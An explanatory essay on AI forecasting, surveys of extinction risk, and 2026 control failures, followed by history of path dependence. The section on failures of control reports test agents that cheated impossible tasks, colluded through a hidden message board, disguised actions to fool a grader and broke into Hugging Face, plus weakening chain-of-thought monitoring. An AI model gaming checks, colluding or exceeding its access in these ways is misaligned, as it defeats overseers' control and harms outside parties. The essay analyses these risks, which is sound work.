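In the second future, AI does nearly all the work of AI development while people choose the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Bottlenecks would still limit its speed. At Anthropic, for example, engineers already produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. Favaro and Clark think current evidence points to this future.

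The third future is full recursive self-improvement, in which people mostly check what the AI systems do. Progress would depend on the supply of computing power and how efficiently AI could use it. Favaro and Clark are least sure what would happen to alignment. Capable systems might solve alignment problems that people have not, or small faults might grow from one generation to the next until nobody could control the result. Even in this future, drug trials, elections and many other processes would take as long as they do now.

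If progress slowed, doubling times would lengthen on tests where models can still score higher, and Anthropic's index would return to the pace it had before October 2025. A shift from the second future to the third would be harder to detect, because both would bring rapid gains on most tests. Changes in AI's judgement would be better signs of that shift. Claude now wins about a fifth of comparisons in which the researcher had chosen well, and it might start to win most of them. It might also solve TasteVal's problems with unpublished methods, or METR's staff might find an AI-designed test worth using. The clearest sign would be if progress continued at the same speed after people stopped choosing the experiments.

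Most of these signs would appear inside the companies first. METR needed 11 weeks of access and the scores of unreleased models to establish that the pace of progress had doubled, and it did so about a year after the change began. A government that followed only public models would learn of the next change even later, and if progress keeps speeding up, AI will advance further during each month of delay.

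## What experts forecast

People rely heavily on expert judgement to predict when AI will outperform humans at everything and whether that will end badly, because tests of today's AI systems cannot show either. Expert judgement is weaker evidence than measurement because nobody has a record of predicting events like these. But experts can consider things that no test covers, such as how governments will react.

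### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four large surveys of people who publish AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, from autumn 2023. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in any of six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied.

The researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, and their 50% date was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Grace and colleagues suggest that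 thinking through particular jobs first, such as surgeon or truck driver, may have made people more cautious.

A smaller change in the question also affected the forecasts. Some people named the year when the chance would reach a given level, while others estimated the chance for a given year. The 50% date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

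Respondents' median estimate of the risk of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI was 5%, and the mean was 16%. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second risk is part of the first and can't be larger, so at least one of these medians is a poor guide to the true risk. Still, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

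Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 10% of those invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. The date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task had moved to 2042, and the equivalent date for every occupation to 2098. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10%. For the next five years, 34% of respondents preferred faster AI progress, 29% the current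 speed and 34% slower progress. They answered before Anthropic released its coding agent, so even the newest large survey contains little evidence of how researchers have reacted to the past two years.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the same respondents put the risk at 1% or less, while another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", so outsiders cannot defer to it as they would to a consensus. This disagreement is a good reason not to treat the 10% median as the experts' shared view. It is also a reason not to treat the risk as negligible, since a quarter of the respondents would not have put it at 25% or more if the field agreed that AI was safe.

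### Who answers, and how seriously to take the number

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a response rate of 15%, and a reader objected in a comment under it that worried people may have been more likely to reply. Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the survey reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

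This largely answers the charge that alarmed specialists inflated the result. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may just be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but not impossible". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower if they first saw the odds of some very rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but nobody seems to have tried the same experiment on them.

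Who is surveyed can also have a large effect on the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares AI researchers with people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, the audience gave a median answer of about 50% to nearly the same question the researchers were asked.

AI Impacts thinks its latest sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Their staff see unreleased models, which makes their opinions more valuable, but they also have more reasons to be biased. People who own shares in an AI company gain if others believe its products will be powerful, and people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Both effects favour forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon, but only the second clearly favours high estimates of risk.

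### An expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, runs a panel that tries to avoid some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. The institute recruited more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, using a demanding definition. The system must be on sale and outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

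These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the figures gives a chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the date at which AGI becomes likelier than not is some years after 2050. (Combining medians in this way is only approximate.)

A looser definition of AGI gives much earlier dates. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. However, 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

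In 2025 the panel's members predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% probability. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question is sounder because members give a probability, though it is still the probability that most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists.

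The panel also estimated how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would match that of a technology of the century, such as electricity, a 24% chance that it would match that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would match that of the rise of humans. The last two figures add up to about a one in three chance of a change at least as large as the start of farming. Estimates for changes on this scale have risen in the nine months since the panel first answered the question, more among superforecasters than among experts.

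*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The report defines rapid progress as AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

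Experts give higher probabilities when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their ratings. For 18 of the 24, they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changed. But the study counted any loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and the world could recover from many such losses. So although the result strongly supports taking AI's dangers seriously, it is only weak evidence that the long-run future is at stake.

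### Individual estimates

Some people who work on AI give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton said 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

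| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | No limit | 10% (median) |
| Expert panel, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Hinton | Extinction | Within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
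| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction, with no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70% |

The three estimates of exactly 10% are not equivalent, because they cover different periods and outcomes. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, while 10% by 2100 is closer to 0.1% a year. Disempowerment would also not necessarily kill anyone, so a person could give it a high probability and still expect few deaths.

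Anyone can check forecasts of a 10% chance of rain by seeing whether it rains on about one in ten of those days. An estimate of a 10% chance of extinction can't be tested this way. It expresses a degree of belief, roughly that the forecaster would consider odds of 9 to 1 against fair. A decade without extinction would not show that either a 10% or a 0.1% estimate was wrong.

Moderate disagreements about each step toward extinction can also multiply into a tenfold difference in the final estimate. Suppose extinction requires that someone builds superintelligence, that it is misaligned, and that people fail to stop it. A person who gives these steps chances of 80%, 50% and 50% arrives at 20%, while someone who gives them 40%, 25% and 20% arrives at 2%. Different expectations about speed can explain much of such a gap on their own, since they change the panel's estimate fivefold.

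Forecasters also make different assumptions about how the world will respond. Williams's figure is for a world in which governments and companies do not act. Some panel members expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity. If a forecast is low because it assumes people will take the danger seriously, it does not justify ignoring the danger.

Some of the best-known people on both sides give no number. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a sceptic, dismisses the best-known scenario of AI takeover as fiction. The clearest sceptical figures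 come from unnamed people, such as the quarter of surveyed researchers who put the risk at 1% or less.

Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His forecast is about AI research, and such a system might still fall short of the expert panel's definition of AGI.

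### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The scenario Marcus dismissed is "AI 2027", which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI agents automate coding and then AI research by 2027, setting off an intelligence explosion. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity around 2030. Not all of the authors expected events to follow this schedule. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explains that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for the explosion, but his median was 2028. A forecast's median can fall after its most likely year when much later dates also get a lot of weight.

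In January 2026, newspapers reported a long delay in the AI 2027 forecast. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, gave the new forecast as the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied that their views had shifted gradually and that the press had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of a new one. But Kokotajlo himself had written that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario.

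The forecast dates then moved earlier. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. By this they mean an AI that a company would rather use alone than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given such an AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

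Forecasters should update their forecasts as evidence arrives, and these forecasters have published revisions in both directions. But the November revision relies mainly on METR's report on Anthropic, including METR's guess that AI itself causes most of the speed-up there. If that guess is wrong, much of the case for the new date no longer holds.

### The record since 2020

The clearest forecasting error so far was underestimating how soon AI would solve a major mathematical problem. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey thought it would take 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million award. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude solved one of them by proving the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community certified the proof as correct. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was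 divided on whether AI would solve such a problem by 2040. The more confident quarter gave it an 81% chance and the less confident quarter 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The panel's forecasts of time horizons were also too cautious. In spring 2026 its experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

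Some forecasts were too fast, especially about how society would react. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compares "AI 2027" with events up to August and puts actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. "AI 2027" was about right on the automation of coding and on how far Chinese models would trail American ones. It also predicted that by then China would have merged its AI projects and the leading American company would be secure against criminal hackers, but neither had happened. Its largest error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI.

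AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in a separate survey about 2025 were about right on test scores, underestimated AI companies' revenue, and overestimated public attention. Experts therefore don't always underestimate AI. Their forecasts have been worst on sudden advances in mathematics and reasonably good on tests where they could extend a recent trend.

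Taken together, the surveys hint at a more general bias among researchers toward revising their forecasts too slowly. The date by which they gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. People who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they should already have allowed for it. Yet the date moved earlier in all three later surveys, twice by five years or more. Researchers who answered in 2024 would probably give earlier dates now.

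### What a wide spread means for urgency

A government that had its safeguards ready on the median date would be too late half the time. Even in the 2023 survey, where the median was 2047, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027. If laws and technical safeguards take years to prepare, a 10% chance is a good reason to start early, just as people insure against fires they do not expect. A reader of Hanania's article argued similarly that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy.

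The same spread weakens the claim that one year is decisive. In the 2023 forecast, the probability rises by 40 percentage points between 2027 and 2047, or about two points a year. Someone who accepts that forecast should expect any given year to pass without the decisive event. Wang's warning about the next 12 months therefore depends either on a much narrower forecast, such as Lifland and colleagues', or on the separate argument that choices made now will limit what people can do when the event comes.

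Experts form their views largely by looking at trends in AI progress, so their opinions don't independently confirm those trends. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 and METR's report on Anthropic should together count as little more than one piece of evidence. Expert opinion adds most on whether alignment will work and whether institutions will respond in time, because there is no trend to extend. Experts also disagree most on those questions and have the least evidence about them. Grace claims that the surveys disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, which is a modest but well-supported claim.

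## What failures of control have shown

Experts disagree most about whether alignment will work, and for a long time they had mostly theory to base their views on. In 2026, several AI systems took serious actions that their developers had forbidden. These failures matter to the claim of a critical juncture because they show how much control people have over the outcome. Fast progress would worry fewer people if developers could reliably direct their systems and check what they were doing, although some would still fear misuse. If developers can't do this, the outcome depends partly on how the systems happen to behave.

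### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The instructions required each agent to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and no other route. The task was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal OpenAI system, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know they were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

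Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also cheated on METR's tests in June.

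OpenAI first said that the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators, however, found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. The agents expected an automated grader to read their records and disqualify them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face hoping to find clues about how the grader worked. In fact, the grader did not check their records for cheating.

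The agents were also surprisingly well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may partly explain this. About 7% of the agents' records contained actions the agents had disguised. Every example of disguise the investigators found was a small trial, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the grader, not people.

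None of this suggests that the agents were trying to hurt anyone. They focused less on Hugging Face after finding nothing useful about the grader. But theorists who expect AI to seek power think it could do so in pursuit of any goal that more access would help it reach, even a harmless one. These agents sought access to pass a test. The incident is weaker support for the idea that AI will seek power everywhere, since the agents sought access for one purpose and gave no sign of trying to keep it.

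Most of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that by then OpenAI's agents had been getting into systems for two months without anyone realising, and had exposed some of OpenAI's own data to the public internet.

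Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). Cotra had seen the evidence firsthand, but this is an impression, and the second half may be much harder than the first. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended, whereas a takeover would require agents that people could not switch off.

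### Why good behaviour may not carry over

Two months after the attack, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do what someone has asked) from value alignment (whether it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar). He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run. It depends on generalisation, because developers need a system to behave well in situations it wasn't trained on, and more capable systems end up in situations less and less like their training.

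Developers mostly use two methods, and Pachocki sees a weakness in each. The first is to reward a model for following written principles while it learns to complete tasks. This works well on average, but only if the training covered situations similar enough to those the model meets later. The July agents kept to a rule against manipulating people to gain access, but broke the spirit of other values OpenAI had taught them. The second is to build on what a model has absorbed from human writing and steer it towards the parts that show good character. Pachocki warns that if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

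Nobody has a theory that predicts how training will generalise, so developers have to watch what their models do. OpenAI depends heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says the method is becoming less reliable, partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. He says models are also getting better at controlling their reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He gives no figures for this decline. As an OpenAI executive, he has little commercial reason to exaggerate the failings of the company's main safety tool, though warnings about a powerful product can also advertise it.

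*Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on how to make AI systems reject dangerous actions, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to reject a catastrophic option the first time it really has one, but developers can only let it practise on staged ones, which a capable model may recognise as staged. Developers therefore have to predict how the AI will behave when the option is real from how it behaved in a somewhat different situation.

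Still, the July agents followed their rule against manipulating people in a situation nobody had planned, which suggests that some training carries over. One rule is weak evidence, though, because the agents acted against other values in the same attack.

Newer models also do better on alignment tests. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on his essay, expresses doubt about this and calls for a more precise claim, such as that Astra misbehaves about half as often in typical tasks. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's Mythos took fewer overeager or mistaken actions than earlier models. But Anthropic pointed out that its best-aligned model so far can also be the one whose failures are most dangerous, because people give a more capable model more important work and watch it less closely.

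### What keeps the risk low

Anthropic still considers the danger from its own models small. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the rating by arguing that the company's models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it did exist.

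METR agreed with Anthropic's low risk rating but not with much of the argument for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attribute the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They call Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubt that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

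Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal, because good safeguards can protect people from stronger models if developers keep improving the safeguards, but protection that comes from a model's weakness disappears as the model improves. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own analysis is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published about two weeks after the first review, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

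### From weak to dangerous

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges that the July attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but argues that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This was one of his two main reasons for calling on companies to slow down.

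The inference is easier to test when broken into parts:

expected damage = number of agents × share that misbehave × share nobody stops in time × damage each can do

If the next generation of agents misbehaves half as often, but companies run four times as many of them and each failure can do five times as much damage, expected damage rises tenfold with monitoring unchanged. To offset the twentyfold growth in numbers and damage, the share that misbehaves would have to fall by 95%. Amodei's argument can therefore hold even if alignment improves, as long as alignment and monitoring improve more slowly than the number of agents and the damage each failure can do grow.

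Nobody can say with confidence whether they will. Researchers can track capability with time horizons and Anthropic's index, but they have no comparable measure of alignment, so "similar misalignment" is hard to define, let alone extrapolate. The formula also treats each agent as a separate risk. In July one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others, which a test of agents working alone would have missed.

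The damage in July stayed small partly because the agents were weak, as Amodei assumes, but also because their aims were narrow. A stronger swarm with the same aims might have fooled the grader sooner and left Hugging Face alone, or it might have broken into far more companies in search of clues. The investigation doesn't settle which, because its scope excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse under other circumstances.

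Some results would count strongly against the inference. One would be if OpenAI gave newer models impossible tasks and a message board like the one in July, and most of them reported the board to staff instead of joining it. Another would be if misbehaviour fell by more than 90% in each of several generations of models, on tests that the models could not tell apart from real work. A third would be if outside testers planted misbehaviour and the companies' monitors caught nearly all of it. A year with little damage would be much weaker evidence, because weak agents would be expected to do little damage even if the argument were right. But if far stronger agents worked for years in large numbers and caused only minor trouble, the argument would become hard to defend.

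The evidence so far has persuaded at least one prominent sceptic that the danger is real. Seth Lazar has written mainly about AI and political power. In a post reproduced in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, he says that people like Cotra were right about the risk of losing control and people like him were wrong. He still doubts that AI will cause human extinction, though he admits that his doubt rests mostly on a prior conviction that humanity is resilient.

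### How common is such behaviour?

The July attack was one of several cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic has since found four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress that this misconfiguration was a better explanation than misaligned goals, then withdrew the statement. An agent that believes its target is imaginary has done less wrong than one that knowingly attacks a real company, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

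Counts like these say little about frequency unless it is clear how many agents had the opportunity to misbehave.

| What researchers counted | Out of how many | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 break-ins by Claude | About 481 million transcripts | Anthropic |
| 44 incidents at four companies | Unknown | The Decoder |
| About 1,200 agents using the message board | Tens of thousands launched | Wijk and colleagues |
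| More than 90% joining the attack | 533 agents active on the board at the time | Wijk and colleagues |

Anthropic's figures work out to one break-in per 120 million transcripts, but most of those agents probably had no chance to break into anything. The scan also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it was not designed to find a model that quietly faked its results. The 90% figure describes agents that had already found the board, often while looking for a way to cheat at an impossible task, and an agent doing ordinary work might behave much better. Neither figure gives the chance that a typical agent would join an attack if it had the opportunity.

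Companies also decide what to report. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who wants to make reporting compulsory, told The Indian Express that he believed the July attack was unprecedented but could not be sure. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hacked another site, a German-language wiki, until Reuters had reported it. A rise in published incidents could therefore mean that agents are behaving worse, or only that companies are looking harder. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed one of its four cases.

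Even a thorough account of an incident may not explain its cause. OpenAI set the scope of the July investigation, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not query the internal model behind 95% of the agents. The records were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the agents' point of view, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data.

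## Why a course taken with AI may be hard to reverse

AI development can be at a critical juncture only if some mistakes with AI have lasting effects. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days and did little damage. If people could recover that easily from every mistake, no particular year would matter much.

Some mistakes are expensive but possible to undo. A company that replaced its programmers with AI, for example, could hire people again. Other mistakes are practically impossible to undo, even though no law of nature prevents it. Australia has tried for more than a century to remove all its wild rabbits and still has them. A few mistakes, such as causing extinction, are permanent. History offers plenty of evidence about choices that were difficult but possible to undo, but the boldest claims about AI concern permanent ones.

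### Path dependence

More than half of the world's railway routes use track 4 feet 8½ inches wide, although engineers have usually preferred a broader one. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert traces this width to George Stephenson, the British railway pioneer, who knew it from the coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it. His track and wagons wore out long ago, but the width survived because railways replaced them piece by piece, and each new set of wheels had to fit the old track. A railway also benefits from using the same track width as its neighbours.

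This is path dependence, in which earlier choices rule out later ones or make them harder to carry out. The economic historian Paul David made the idea famous with a study of the typewriter keyboard, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He argued that typing schools happened to teach touch typing first on the QWERTY layout. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists knew, which led more people to learn QWERTY.

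*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how people who each choose sensibly can end up with the worse technology. In one version of its model, technology A gives its first user a payoff of 10, and technology B gives only 4. The payoff from A rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it, and the payoff from B rises by 3 for every ten who adopt B. Each newcomer picks A because its payoff is higher at that moment. After 90 users, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if the same people had chosen it. A government that acted at the start would need to subsidise about 20 users of B before B could compete without help. If it waited until 90 people used A, it would need to subsidise about 50, at roughly six times the total cost.

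The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that people who can see a better outcome have a reason to bring it about. For example, the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. They also found that the main rival to QWERTY was at most 2–6% more efficient, so the world may not have lost much. Puffert answers that their remedy needs foresight, which people seldom have about a new technology. The remedy also needs someone who can profit from the better path. This is harder with AI, because a company can charge customers for a more capable model but cannot charge everyone who benefits from avoiding a catastrophe.

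Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets are. Political change usually requires many people to act together, formal institutions resist it, people in authority can use their position to gain more, and policy failures are often hard to recognise. To show why timing matters, Pierson describes an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the red share rises from a half to two-thirds, and red becomes three times as likely as black to end up in the majority. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a single draw changes the share by less than one percentage point. Political scientists call periods that resemble the first few draws "critical junctures".

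The theory of path dependence gives good reason to expect early choices about AI to matter, but it does not show that they will be permanent. Page (2006) complains in *Path Dependence* that people now apply the term to almost any process with increasing returns. Pierson uses a definition from the political scientist Margaret Levi, which requires only that reversal be very difficult. Levi compares history to a tree in which a climber can move from one branch to another. Railways in the American South made such a move in 1886, when they agreed to shift more than 11,000 miles of track to a new gauge within about two days. Anyone who predicts lock-in from AI therefore has to explain what would stop people from organising a similar change.

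### The Collingridge dilemma

Early choices are also the ones people understand least. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming", a phrase from the book quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). Part of the difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that groups with an interest in keeping the technology grow up around it and obstruct control.

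In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic first asked for light rules and now wants strict ones. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Laws written then might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed measures that would "preserve optionality", such as export controls on chips and laws that make developers disclose their safety tests.

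Amodei changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview showed how good AI had become at hacking. He now wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants governments to be able to block a model that fails.

This is a reasonable answer to the first half of the dilemma, but AI may leave little time between the two halves. Amodei says that it was too early to write good binding rules in 2024, and that by mid-2026 governments were at least a year behind. He expects that AI may later need much stricter control, more like that of nuclear material, but declines to propose it yet, so the same problem could return with higher stakes. The second half is already visible, since Anthropic plans to spend heavily to promote its own proposal for regulating companies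 like itself. Even if the proposal is good, legislators now have to write the rules under pressure from an industry that did not exist a decade ago.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He preferred choices that people could correct cheaply if they turned out badly.

### The value of waiting

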